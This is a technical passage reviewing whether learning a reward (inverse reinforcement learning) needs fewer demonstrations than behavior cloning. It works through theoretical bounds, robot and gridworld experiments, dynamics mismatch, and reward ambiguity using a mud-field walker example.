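This is close to the game that Syed and Schapire used for rewards, but it uses value functions instead, so the learner never has to plan. The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the size of the value class and doesn't depend on the number of states. The guarantee is loose. For the fork and a 10% loss, the formula gives about 150,000 questions, omitting constants, and a variant that reuses the teacher's answers reduces this to about 550.

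The table gives the results for episodes of more than one step. "Yes" means the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the episode length, the required precision and the logarithm of the class size. DAgger is an interactive form of cloning that trains on the teacher's answers in states the learner has reached.

| The learner's class contains | Recordings only | Practice and questions to the teacher |
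|---|---|---|
| The true reward | No | No |
| The teacher's value function | No | Yes (OVI) |
| The teacher's policy | Yes (behavior cloning) | Yes (DAgger) |

Each "no" refers to the worst environment. Recordings are enough for a value learner if the teacher is optimal and the teacher's own walks cover every state the learner might reach, but Viano and colleagues don't expect this to be easy in practice. Knowing the reward, as in the first row, is still useful, but it has to come with something else, such as a map.

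### An experiment with small networks

Viano and colleagues tested the value and policy rows of this table on four simulated control tasks from the Gymnasium library: CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm), Pendulum and LunarLander. In each task, the teacher was a neural network with two layers of 64 units, trained by reinforcement learning. The learners also had two layers, with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 units per layer. A narrow network probably can't represent the teacher's policy, which breaks the assumption cloning relies on.

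Learners that worked from recordings received 10 of the teacher's trajectories. Interactive learners had 10 rounds, and in each round the teacher labeled one of the learner's own trajectories with the actions the teacher would have taken. The researchers ran every experiment with 50 random seeds. They tested OVI, cloning, DAgger and SPOIL, which learns values from recordings. SPOIL's guarantee needs a function class that contains the value function of every policy the learner might try, a much stronger requirement than containing only the teacher's.

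| Method | Learns | Source of the teacher's actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Policy | Recordings | Good in all four tasks with 64 units, worse as the network shrinks |
| DAgger | Policy | Questions | The same pattern, but better than the methods using recordings in Pendulum and LunarLander |
| SPOIL | Values | Recordings | Clearly better than the policy methods in CartPole and Acrobot, but generally gets worse faster than OVI as the network shrinks |
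| OVI | Values | Questions | The best overall across the widths, and still good with 2 units |

With equal networks, all four methods eventually matched the teacher, so learning values brought no clear benefit when the policy was easy to represent. With small networks, learning values mattered more in CartPole and Acrobot, and asking questions mattered more in the other two tasks. The researchers call it an open question why the tasks differ.

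The OVI in these tests differs slightly from the one in the theorem. It learns one policy for all steps of the episode, and it worked better when the researchers added states from the teacher's trajectories to the learner's own. They also tuned every method with equal networks and kept those settings for the smaller ones, which could favor methods that are less sensitive to the settings. A separate test in an artificial environment shows the mechanism more clearly. In that test, OVI's total reward approached the teacher's much faster than DAgger's did, but its behavior never became more similar to the teacher's, so it had learned a different way to do as well.

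### Known dynamics, practice, or neither

So how many demonstrations a reward learner needs depends on what else it has. Suppose the gates are unmarked, as before, and the penalty for mud is unknown again. The teacher can choose where its demonstrations start, and the learner can choose where it practices.

| What the learner has | Demonstrations | Practice walks | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A map that shows where every gate leads | 2 | 0 | Yes |
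| The chance to practice | 2 | 998 | Yes |
| Neither | 1,000 | 0 | No |

Each practice walk can replace one demonstration here, because a single walk through either gate shows where both lead. Practice can't replace the last two demonstrations, though, because the learner's own walks never show how much the teacher minds mud.

**Known dynamics.** A learner that fully knows its environment's dynamics needs the fewest demonstrations but more computation. Abbeel and Ng's method plans again each time it changes its reward weights, and Viano and colleagues note that later methods also have to plan or train a policy repeatedly as the learned reward changes. The computation can be infeasible even when the dynamics are trivial. The hedging learner of Joshi and colleagues has to find the answer with the most votes, and there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers if each has 100 tokens with only 10 options per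 token.

A value function would break this search into 100 small ones, since the learner could choose the best next token each time. But the learner would then need a teacher that can comment on the learner's own attempts, and a class of functions that contains the teacher's value after every token, which is harder to supply than a test of the finished answer. Viano and colleagues point out that developers already use models that score individual reasoning steps and larger models that correct smaller ones as they write, though they did not test OVI on language models.

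A learner that can practice, either in a simulator or in the real environment, can learn the dynamics itself. For problems small enough to list every state, Viano and colleagues credit Xu and colleagues (2023) with showing that practice without rewards can replace knowing the dynamics in advance, with as few demonstrations as any method can guarantee. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quick and safe practice is. A walker can try 998 gates in an afternoon, but it would be dangerous for a car to learn by trial which maneuvers end in a collision.

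The popular adversarial methods tend to need a lot of practice in the environment, and their training is hard to stabilize because the reward keeps changing. Newer methods such as IQ-Learn learn one value function that represents both the reward and the policy, which avoids alternating between the two.

A learner with only recordings can estimate the dynamics from them, but only where the teacher has been. Syed and Schapire's cautious learner estimates the outcomes of moves that the teacher makes often and treats every other move as leading to a dead end. In problems with few states, this keeps their guarantee but requires somewhat more demonstrations. At the unmarked gates, the learner would go only through gates that it had seen the teacher use, so it would effectively be cloning the teacher's behavior. Something similar can happen to IQ-Learn. According to Viano and colleagues, Xu and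 colleagues (2026) showed that objectives like IQ-Learn's can reduce to behavior cloning.

A designer who has only recordings may do better to look for a small policy class directly. The 1,000 demonstrations in the table assume a learner that knows nothing about how the gates are arranged. If the designer knows that the detour gate is always nearer the river, and the learner can see the river, a cloner with cutoff rules again needs two demonstrations.

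### When the learner's model is wrong

The learner's map may also contain mistakes. Suppose all the gates have signs, but the map lists the detour from state 300 as 330 steps long when it is really 300. When the teacher takes this detour, the learner concludes that crossing the field costs at least 330, although the true cost is 300.5. If the teacher then crosses the field in state 340, the learner puts the cost between 330 and 340. It therefore takes the detour in states 301 to 330, where it should cross the field. One wrong entry has caused 30 mistakes in states where the map is correct. The shared weight applies what the learner infers from one demonstration to every state, including any error. A table learner is unaffected because it doesn't use the map.

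If the teacher shows state 301 instead of 340, the learner can at least tell that something is wrong, because the cost would have to be both at least 330 and at most 301, and no reward satisfies both conditions.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, a 2016 paper, raised this problem and noted that nobody seemed to have studied how well IRL copes with wrong transition models. Later work measured it. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits the error in the learned reward into a part from the estimated dynamics and a part from the estimated behavior of the teacher. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out the same split for several agents acting together. For every reward r that fits the true teacher and environment, some reward r̂ that fits the estimates satisfies

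|r(s,a) − r̂(s,a)| ≤ ζ·1[π(a|s) = 0 and π̂(a|s) > 0] + γ Σ |V(s′)(P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a))|

Here π and P are the teacher's true policy and the true dynamics, and the hats mark the learner's estimates. The bracket equals 1 if the learner's estimated policy includes an action that the teacher never takes, and 0 otherwise, and ζ sets the size of the penalty for this. The sum adds up the errors in the next-state probabilities, each multiplied by the size of that state's value. The inequality guarantees that a nearly correct reward is among the rewards that fit, but not that the learner will pick it.

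To find out how much reward the learner loses, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, let the teacher act in one environment and the learner in another that differs only in its dynamics. The learner uses *maximum causal entropy* IRL. It looks for a policy that visits each state as often as the teacher does and is otherwise as random as possible. The comparison is with the policy the same learner would have found if the teacher had demonstrated in the learner's own environment. The difference in total reward is at most

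γ·R_max/(1 − γ)² · d

where R_max is the largest size of the reward in any state. The distance d between the environments is the sum of the differences between the probabilities of the next states, for whichever state and action makes this sum largest.

The factor multiplying d is large when future rewards count heavily. On the grid with 128 × 128 cells, with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is 9,900. Suppose moves fail 31% of the time in the learner's simulator but 30% of the time in the real grid, and a failed move can go in any of the four directions. Then d is 0.015, and the bound allows a loss of about 149, which is more than the best possible total of 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the simulator's failure rate would have to be within about 0.07 percentage points of the real one. Estimating the rate that precisely takes about 460,000 moves, even if the learner knows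 that the rate is the same in every cell and can pool the data from all of them.

In many environments the loss will be far smaller than the bound, since d depends on the worst state and action, which the learner may never encounter. But the paper proves that the bound is tight, so the loss can be that large in some environments. The researchers suggest using the formula to estimate how accurate a simulator has to be. It may understate the accuracy needed, because it covers only the loss in the learner's own environment. If that environment is the simulator, moving the policy to the real world can add another error.

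Two other results agree with this. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) studies a learner that builds a model of the dynamics into its reward, and finds that the loss goes to zero as the model's error does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) estimates the dynamics from random samples and then infers the reward, and finds that the estimation errors grow less in the second step when the discount factor is lower.

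A mismatch can also make the learner's task impossible. If the best action in the learner's environment reaches some state 60% of the time and the worst reaches it 40% of the time, no policy can match a teacher who gets there 90% of the time. The 2020 paper by Viano and colleagues tests for such cases by checking whether a set of linear equations for the visit frequencies has a solution. The paper presents the test as exact, but the equations allow negative probabilities. In this example, one solution takes the best action with probability 2.5 and the worst with probability −1.5. Matching is therefore impossible if the equations have no solution, but it can also be impossible when they have one.

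One remedy is to train for a range of environments. The learner assumes that, with a small probability at each step, an opponent chooses its next state, and it looks for a policy that still does well. This covers every environment within a chosen distance of the learner's own. In the experiments, this method performed more consistently than the standard one when the dynamics differed. The designer has to choose the distance, and a learner that prepares for large differences will be needlessly cautious if the real ones are small.

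The teacher may have a wrong map as well. Suppose the teacher believes that the field is 120 cells wide instead of 100. It expects the crossing to cost 120 × 3.005 = 360.6, so it switches from the detour to the mud between states 360 and 361. A learner that assumes the teacher's map is correct infers a mud cost of about 3.6 and makes the same 60 mistakes as the teacher. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* therefore estimates the teacher's reward, the teacher's beliefs about the dynamics and the real dynamics together. In this example the teacher's choices can't separate its reward from its beliefs, because a cost of about 3.6 and a field of 100 cells lead to the same choices as a cost of 3.005 and a field of 120. The learner would need another way to find out how wide the teacher thinks the field is.

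## Do experiments show that reward learners need fewer demonstrations?

Some experiments show that reward learners need fewer demonstrations, and a few show that they need a fifth as many or fewer. In most of these experiments, though, the reward learner also had an advantage the cloner lacked, usually millions of steps of practice. Only a handful limited the learner to a small class of rewards, although the argument for teaching rewards depends on that limit.

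Recent experiments often fix the number of demonstrations. Li and colleagues gave every learner on their 9 × 9 grid one trajectory, and Viano and colleagues gave ten to the learners that worked from recordings, so neither result shows how many more behavior cloning would have needed. For language models, Joshi and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect reward learners to need fewer demonstrations, but no experiment. Most comparisons that vary the number of demonstrations, or test learners outside the demonstrated situations, use simulated robots.

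### Reaching for targets outside the demonstrations

In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) taught a simulated robot arm with seven joints to move its gripper to a target point. The robot had 20 time steps and succeeded if the gripper got within 10 cm of the target. All 100 demonstrations had targets inside a cube with 20 cm sides. The test targets came from larger cubes, the largest with 55 cm sides and 21 times the volume of the training cube.

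The researchers compared a cloner with three methods that learn a reward along the way, each using a neural network for the reward:

- **GAIL** (generative adversarial imitation learning), introduced by Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's behavior from the teacher's. The policy earns reward for behavior that the classifier takes for the teacher's.
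- **AIRL** (adversarial IRL) works similarly but builds the classifier so that it contains a separate reward function, which the learner can keep after training.
- **BC-IRL** lets the policy take one step of reinforcement learning with the current reward, then compares the policy's actions with the teacher's in the demonstrated states. It changes the reward in the direction that would have brought those actions closer together. The teacher's actions affect only the reward, never the policy directly.

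AIRL and BC-IRL each learn both a policy and a reward, and the researchers tested the two separately. In one test, they ran the learned policy unchanged on the new targets. In the other, they discarded that policy and used the learned reward to train a new one by trial and error on the new targets, without further demonstrations. The table gives the share of successful reaches, averaged over three training runs with 100 test episodes each.

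| What the robot used on the new targets | 25 cm cube | 40 cm cube | 55 cm cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 86% | 56% | 35% |
| GAIL's policy | 88% | 58% | 37% |
| AIRL's policy | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| BC-IRL's policy | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| New policy trained with AIRL's reward | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| New policy trained with BC-IRL's reward | 100% | 100% | 76% |

Without practice among the new targets, the GAIL and AIRL policies did about as well as the cloned one. Most of the gain came from that practice, a second round of training that wasn't possible for the cloned policy. It didn't help AIRL with the largest cube, though.

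In another test, Szot and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 5 to 100. With only 5, a new policy trained with BC-IRL's reward reached every target in the 40 cm cube and 69% of those in the 55 cm cube. The cloner reached 56% and 35% with 100 demonstrations. That is a large reduction in demonstrations for anyone who can easily practice in the new setting. The size of the reduction is uncertain, though, because the researchers didn't run the cloner with other numbers of demonstrations, or with demonstrations spread over the larger cubes.

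A simpler task shows why the two learned rewards behaved so differently. A point has to move to the center of a square, and the learner sees four demonstrations of five steps, one from each corner. AIRL's reward was high along the four demonstrated paths and low everywhere else, so it gave a policy almost no guidance from a new starting point between those paths. BC-IRL's reward increased toward the center from everywhere. After training from new starting points, the average squared distance to the goal was 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward and 0.53 with AIRL's. When the researchers tripled the amount of practice, AIRL's figure fell to 0.08, because the point eventually found the high reward at the center by chance.

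The reward network in this task has 513 adjustable numbers, fitted to 20 demonstrated steps. A person could have written the reward as the distance to the goal, and in a harder version with an obstacle, the researchers tried something close to this. A hand-written reward for each reduction in distance trained policies better than the learned reward did, but a reward paid only at the goal failed because the policy rarely found it. So the shortest description of a task can be hard to learn from. In the same version, BC-IRL's average squared distance to the goal when starting from new points was 0.79, against 0.83 for an older method, which is no real difference given an uncertainty of 0.65.

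### Ten demonstrations from the same starting position

Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, designed a set of tests to check whether a robot has learned the goal of a task or only copied the motion. A small robot with a gripper pushes colored blocks around a flat workspace. There are eight tasks, such as pushing a block into the opposite corner or arranging all the blocks in a line. Every demonstration of a task starts from the same arrangement. The tests then change one thing at a time, such as the blocks' colors or positions. A score of 0 means the robot did no better than standing still, and 1 means a perfect result.

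A cloner and GAIL were trained on ten demonstrations per task, five times each. Both worked from camera-like images. The scores below are averages over all tasks.

| Test | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Same arrangement as in the demonstrations | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Everything shifted by up to 5% of the possible range | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| New block shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| New block colors | 0.39 | 0.27 |
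| Completely new layout | 0.14 | 0.22 |

GAIL is slightly ahead in four of the five tests, but the standard deviations range from 0.16 to 0.42, partly because the tasks differ in difficulty. Both learners did badly with new layouts. In one task, the robot had to push out the one block whose color didn't match its surroundings, but the robot drove forward in much the same arc wherever it started.

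These failures don't show that the goal is as hard to generalize as the motion. The researchers tested the policy GAIL had learned in the original arrangement on new ones, without letting it use its reward to plan or practice there. Tested the same way, the reward learners in the reaching experiment also did little better than cloning. Ten demonstrations from one arrangement also repeat much of the same information. In the walker's world, ten walks that all start in state 300 show only that a mud cell costs at least 3, which one walk shows too.

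*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishes demonstrations that vary the surroundings and objects from demonstrations repeated under the same conditions. According to the survey, the success of a robot trained to copy demonstrations depends on whether they cover the states it later encounters. A small error on the recorded actions therefore doesn't guarantee success, so the survey recommends also testing the robot on whole tasks.

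For new layouts, the robot's view mattered more than whether it learned a reward. By default, the image was centered on the robot and turned with it. When Toyer and colleagues used a fixed view of the workspace instead, scores on new layouts fell from 0.14 to 0.04 for cloning and from 0.22 to 0.03 for GAIL. In a task where the robot has to drive into a colored region, for example, the centered view let it learn to turn until the region was straight ahead and then drive forward. This short rule works wherever the region is, much like the cutoff rule for the walker. The researchers also tried apprenticeship learning, which uses a reward linear in features, but couldn't get it to work well on most tasks.

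### Learning the features from earlier tasks

The robot in those tests had never seen a block before its ten demonstrations, while people bring a lot of experience to a new task. In *Basis for Intentions*, Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022) tried to give a reward learner similar experience.

The BASIS method first practices on several tasks in the same environment, with the rewards visible. In a fruit-picking grid, each of these tasks rewards one kind of fruit. BASIS learns a set of features that can express all the rewards, a weight vector for each task, and how much of each feature it will collect after each action. These totals are the feature expectations μ(s,a) from the inequalities that define a teaching set, which other learners have to compute by planning.

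Then a teacher demonstrates a new goal, such as a strong preference for red fruit, some interest in orange and none in green. BASIS starts with the average of the old weights and adjusts it until the actions with a high w·μ(s,a) are the ones the teacher chose. It also corrects the totals μ(s,a), because the teacher's policy differs from those the learner practiced. If the features are suitable, the learner mostly has to find a short list of weights.

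The researchers varied the number of demonstrations in the fruit grid and two driving simulators, with ten runs for each setting. They compared BASIS with IQ-Learn, with another IRL method that learns from scratch, and with a version of BASIS that practiced on other teachers' demonstrations instead of on rewards. In the fruit grid and on the highway, BASIS beat the best result from any of these methods with less than a third of the demonstrations. After 100 demonstrations in the fruit grid, it predicted the teacher's reward more accurately than the others did after 1,000. But even with 10,000 demonstrations, its behavior earned a total reward about 15 below the teacher's 40.

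The comparison didn't include a plain cloner. The nearest equivalent was a network trained on the same earlier tasks, without learning features or weights, that then copied the teacher's actions. It did worse than BASIS in all three environments, which suggests that separating features from weights helps somewhat beyond the effect of the earlier training. But in the roundabout simulator, this network beat two of the three other methods, so the earlier training alone also helped considerably. A version of BASIS without that training did badly in the roundabout simulator but well in the other two environments.

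This is fairly good evidence that a compact reward reduces the number of demonstrations a learner needs. But a designer has to choose practice tasks relevant to what the teacher will want. If the practice tasks rewarded only the color of the fruit and the teacher cared about ripeness, the learner would need as many demonstrations as it did before the practice.

### Simulated robots and few trajectories

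The best-known comparison with varying numbers of demonstrations is by Ho and Ermon. They used nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid body with 17 controls run. In each task, the teacher was a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. The four learners used policy networks of the same size:

- a cloner;
- a learner that matches feature totals, with the class of linear rewards from Abbeel and Ng;
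- a learner based on Syed and Schapire's game, which also uses linear rewards;
- GAIL, with a neural network as the reward.

The table shows some of the results, rescaled so that acting at random scores 0 and the teacher scores 100.

| Task | Trajectories | Cloning | Linear reward (Abbeel and Ng) | Linear reward (Syed and Schapire) | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1 | 29 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
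| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 4 | 1 | 100 | 86 | 101 |
| Hopper | 25 | 95 | 93 | 97 | 100 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 4 | −4 | 21 | 27 | 101 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 84 | 17 | 24 | 108 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 4 | 39 | −46 | −132 | 76 |
| Ant | 25 | 77 | −118 | −74 | 98 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 13 | 53 | 53 | 107 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 59 | 54 | 53 | 108 |
| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | 4 | 82 | not reported | not reported | 28 |
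| Reacher | 11 | 95 | not reported | not reported | 95 |

In Hopper, GAIL matched the teacher after 4 trajectories, while the cloner needed 25 to come close. In HalfCheetah, the cloner hadn't caught up even with 25. The saving in these tasks is at least sixfold and may be larger, because GAIL often matched the teacher with the smallest number of trajectories tried. The exception was Reacher, where the cloner did much better than GAIL with 4 trajectories, even though the table reports GAIL's result for the best of its three settings.

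To do this, GAIL practiced for 25 million simulator steps in HalfCheetah and 75 million in Humanoid, while the cloner didn't practice at all. Ho and Ermon point out that this is about as much practice as the teacher needed to learn the task from the true reward. The result is useful when demonstrations are hard to collect and a simulator is available, but it doesn't show that GAIL uses information more efficiently overall.

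The scores for the larger robots are also less certain than they look, because each appears to come from a single trained policy, tested 50 times. For the pole, Reacher and two other simple tasks, the researchers averaged over seven training runs. In Walker, another two-legged robot, the cloner scored 89 with 11 trajectories, but 19 with 18 trajectories and 24 with 25. More data is unlikely to have made it so much worse, so differences of that size between individual policies must be common.

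A reward class can also be too small. The linear rewards did very well with one trajectory in the pole task, but in Ant they produced policies worse than random at every number of trajectories tested. Ho and Ermon explain that these methods only match the teacher on the rewards in their class. If none of those rewards describes the teacher's behavior well, a learner can match the teacher on all of them and still behave quite differently, even with more demonstrations.

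### What thinning does to the cloner

Each trajectory in this experiment was thinned to about 50 state-action pairs. A full episode lasts up to 200 steps in the pole task and up to 1,000 in the running-robot simulators. Four thinned trajectories of a running robot therefore give about 200 pairs instead of up to 4,000. The cloner also set aside 30% of its data to decide when to stop training, which left about 140 pairs to train on.

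Thinning the demonstrations hurts a cloner more than a learner that matches averages. Neighboring steps of a run are similar, so one step in 20 is enough for a reasonable estimate of how fast the robot moves or how often it is upright. But a cloner also has to choose actions for the 19 steps between recorded ones, and in a fast movement each may need a different action. GAIL can learn these actions through practice, because its classifier scores whatever the robot tries.

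The Reacher results support this explanation. The cloner did best on Reacher, where episodes last only 50 steps, so the recordings were probably complete. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Reacher also differs from the running tasks in other ways.

*Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examined the effect directly by studying ValueDice, a later adversarial method reported to beat cloning when learning from recordings alone. The paper showed that ValueDice can reduce to cloning in that setting. With complete trajectories, cloning with weight decay, a standard way to prevent overfitting by keeping the network's weights small, also nearly matched the teacher. With thinned trajectories, ValueDice stopped working.

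This result changes how to read the sixfold saving in Hopper. Someone who has recorded a whole run already has all 1,000 steps, so thinning the data saves the teacher no effort. Thinning makes the test harder, which helps tell methods apart, but the number of trajectories a cloner needs with thinned data is a poor guide to the number it needs in practice.

### When the true reward gives the cloner an advantage

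To test whether estimating a reward is worthwhile, Piot and colleagues compared a cloner with two IRL methods on 100 randomly generated problems. Each problem had 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions, and each action led to one of 2 to 5 next states. The methods learned from a single trajectory of 50 to 500 steps. For each problem and trajectory length, the researchers drew 100 data sets, far more repetition than in the robot experiments.

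The cloner was a table learner that kept a separate score for each action in each state. The IRL methods searched for a reward that was a weighted sum of features, then planned with full knowledge of the dynamics. One of them also received 50 short trajectories from a policy that chose actions at random.

The theory in the paper favors the cloner. If it picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states, its loss is at most

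2·R_max·ε/(1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest size of a reward. (This holds when the training states occur as often as they do in the teacher's behavior in the long run.) The corresponding bound for one of the IRL methods has a similar term, a multiplier that can be larger than 1, and an extra term for errors in the estimated feature expectations. Piot and colleagues conclude that by this analysis, estimating a reward "only adds errors." But both are upper bounds, and with γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, they are weak. At ε = 1%, the cloner's bound is 200·R_max, which is the largest loss possible in any case.

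The experiments gave a different answer, and it depended on the teacher's reward:

- When the researchers drew a separate random reward for every combination of state and action, the cloner did quite well.
- When the reward depended only on the state, or was zero almost everywhere, the cloner did much worse than the IRL methods.
- When they also changed the dynamics after the demonstrations, the IRL methods gained an even clearer advantage.

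Piot and colleagues explain this by how far ahead the learner has to plan. If each action has its own reward, the teacher's choice mostly reflects the immediate reward, so planning adds little. But when only a few distant states are rewarded, an action matters only because of where it leads, and the learner can work that out by planning, even for states missing from the demonstrations.

The length of the reward is another possible reason. In a problem with 75 states and 7 actions, a separate reward for each pair of state and action takes 525 numbers, while the policy is a list of 75 actions. A reward that depends only on the state takes 75 numbers, and fewer if most are zero. The IRL methods gained most where the reward was short compared with the policy, as expected from the argument for teaching rewards. But the experiment changed the length of the reward and the need to look ahead together,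 so it can't separate their effects.

An older experiment on a real robot shows the same advantage of planning. In *Robot Learning From Demonstration* (Atkeson and Schaal, 1997), a robot arm learned to swing up a pendulum after a person had demonstrated it. Repeating the person's motion didn't work. The robot then learned a reward from the demonstration and a model of the pendulum from its own attempts, and by planning with both it learned the task quickly. However, replaying a fixed motion is a weaker method than a cloned policy that reacts to the state of the pendulum.

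### Which experiments used a small reward class?

To test the argument for teaching a reward, an experiment needs a small reward class that contains a good description of the teacher's goal. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an imitation problem *well-specified* when the learner's class of policies or rewards can reproduce the teacher's behavior exactly. By that standard, the experiments fall into three groups.

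| Experiment | Rewards the learner considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Small class that fits the task** | | |
| Abbeel and Ng, 128 × 128 grid | Weights on 64 known regions | Reward learner needed far fewer trajectories than three cloners |
| Li and colleagues, 9 × 9 grid | One value per block of cells | Reward learner ahead with one trajectory if blocks were large |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Weights on features from earlier tasks | Ahead of other reward learners with a third of the demonstrations, but no plain cloner |
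| **Small class that may not fit** | | |
| Ho and Ermon, linear rewards | Weighted sums of given features | Excellent in the pole task, worse than random in Ant |
| Piot and colleagues | Weighted sums of features | Depended on the true reward |
| **Neural rewards** | | |
| Ho and Ermon, GAIL | Any reward the network can represent | Ahead of cloning except in Reacher, with thinned data and much practice |
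| Toyer and colleagues, GAIL | Any reward the network can represent | Little difference from cloning |
| Szot and colleagues | Any reward the network can represent | Ahead of cloning after practice in the new setting |

The neural rewards are a weak test because the reward class isn't smaller than the policy class. Ho and Ermon gave both networks two hidden layers of 100 units each. In Humanoid, the policy network takes in 376 numbers, produces 17, and has about 49,500 weights. The reward network takes in the 376 numbers and the 17 controls, produces one score, and has about 49,600 weights.

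A GAIL reward isn't a lasting description of the goal either, because it depends on what the policy is currently doing wrong. If the policy behaves exactly like the teacher, even the best classifier can't distinguish the two, so the reward becomes the same everywhere and can't help the robot plan in a new place. Demonstrations from one fixed environment also generally leave the reward ambiguous, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes, so a flexible reward network can learn one that works only there.

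The most flexible reward, with a separate value for each action in each state, takes as many demonstrations as a table learner needs, as with the walker's 2,000 unrelated paths. GAIL needs fewer on robots because its network treats similar states alike, as a cloner's network does, and because it can practice. A cloned robot that stumbles into a posture missing from the recordings has no example to follow. A robot trained with GAIL has already stumbled many times during training, and the classifier rewarded the movements that led back to the teacher's way of running. This advantage comes from practice rather than from a short description of the goal.

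The experiments with a small, suitable reward class agree with the argument, but none of them included a cloner with equally good assumptions, such as the one with the cutoff rule, whose class is small and contains the teacher's policy. Abbeel and Ng's region rules were compact but couldn't represent the teacher's policy. The cloners of Li and colleagues and of Piot and colleagues learned each state separately, and Abdulhai and colleagues didn't include a plain cloner.

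## Does the learned reward still work when the environment changes?

The best argument for teaching a reward is that it can stay useful after the environment changes. Suppose someone drains half of the walker's field, so that crossing it takes 50 cells of mud instead of 100. The learner knows from the demonstrations in states 300 and 301 that the penalty for each mud cell is between 3 and 3.01, so it expects a total penalty between 150 and 150.5 for the crossing. It plans again and takes the detour in states 1 to 150 and the mud in all the others. That is the best choice in every state, and the learner needed no new demonstrations to find it.

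A cloner that learned its cutoff rule from the same two demonstrations still takes the detour up to state 300, which is now wrong in the 150 states from 151 to 300. From state 300 it walks 300 steps to avoid a crossing that costs 150.25. Averaged over all starting places, its mistakes add about 11 to the cost of a walk. Two new demonstrations, in states 150 and 151, would correct the rule, but only until the width of the field changes again. After ten such changes, the cloner has needed 22 demonstrations and the reward learner two. (A cloner that received the number of mud cells as an input could learn the rule "take the detour if it is shorter than about three steps per mud cell," which also survives the change. Its designer would have to know in advance that the number of cells matters.)

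### What two demonstrations leave open

The same two demonstrations are less conclusive if the field gets wider. With 1,000 cells of mud, they show only that the total penalty for crossing is between 3,000 and 3,010. If there are also new starting places with longer detours, the learner can't determine whether to cross when the detour takes 3,001 to 3,009 steps. The range of possible penalties is ten times wider than it was with 100 cells, where it was too narrow to matter. The problem is still small, because the true penalty is 3,005 and the worst mistake wastes about 4 steps.

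Sand is a bigger problem. Suppose the wind covers the 100 cells with sand, which the learner can recognize but has never seen the teacher cross or avoid. The two demonstrations contain no information about the cost of sand, and a million demonstrations in the muddy field wouldn't either. (The next section covers features the learner can't recognize at all.)

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for when such gaps matter. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the rewards that would have produced the same data lead to the same result in that use. For the walker, the rewards that fit the two demonstrations all lead to the same behavior with 50 cells of mud, nearly the same behavior with 1,000, and completely different behavior with sand. Skalse and colleagues also prove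 that if an intermediate result is too ambiguous for a purpose, everything computed from it is too, so a better algorithm can't recover information missing from the data.

The table applies this test to the main kinds of ambiguity.

| What the demonstrations may leave open | In the same environment | After the dynamics change |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reward is zero everywhere | Harmful, because every action looks optimal | Harmful |
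| The scale of the reward | Harmless | Harmless, unless someone adds another reward |
| Potential-based shaping | Harmless | Harmless if the reward belongs to the move actually made, but it can be harmful if the reward belongs to the action |
| Weights that no choice depended on | Harmless | Harmful if the new environment makes choices depend on them |

Learners that don't allow ties already exclude the zero reward.

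The scale of the learned reward matters when a new reward is added to it. If the learner gives a plain step a penalty of 2 and a mud cell a penalty of 6.01, double the true values, the best choices are the same as before for any field width. But suppose the walker now also gets a bonus of 200 for crossing the field. At the true scale, the net penalty for crossing is 300.5 − 200 = 100.5, so the detour is better up to state 100. At the doubled scale, the net penalty is 601 − 200 = 401 and each detour step has a penalty of 2, so the learner takes the detour up to state 200 and is wrong in 100 states.

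### Does the walker dislike the gate or the bog?

Potential-based shaping is the least obvious kind of ambiguity. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ with action a to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding up the rewards along a route cancels the potentials of the states in between, because each is added once and subtracted once. If the end state's potential is zero, only the starting state's potential remains. Every route from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best route does not change.

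Suppose the walker stands in front of two gates. The green gate leads home over dry ground, and the red gate leads home through a bog. Crossing the bog gives a reward of −10. The routes are otherwise identical, and there is no discounting. If the bog has potential −10 and every other state has potential 0, the shaped reward is −10 for entering the bog and 0 for crossing it. Each route's total reward is unchanged, so the teacher takes the green gate under either reward.

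The learned reward can fail if the learner stores it by state and action, as many do. The learner then assigns a penalty of 10 to taking the red gate. Suppose someone swaps the paths, so that the bog lies behind the green gate. The learner's map is up to date, but its reward still penalizes the red gate and not the bog, so it walks through the green gate into the bog, whereas the teacher would have switched to the red gate.

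The problem remains even if the reward is stored by state, action and next state. Nobody could reach the bog through the green gate in the old environment, so the demonstrations are compatible with any reward for that move. Skalse and colleagues class this as part of a separate kind of ambiguity called S′-redistribution, which covers every change to the reward that leaves the average reward of each action in each state the same under the old dynamics.

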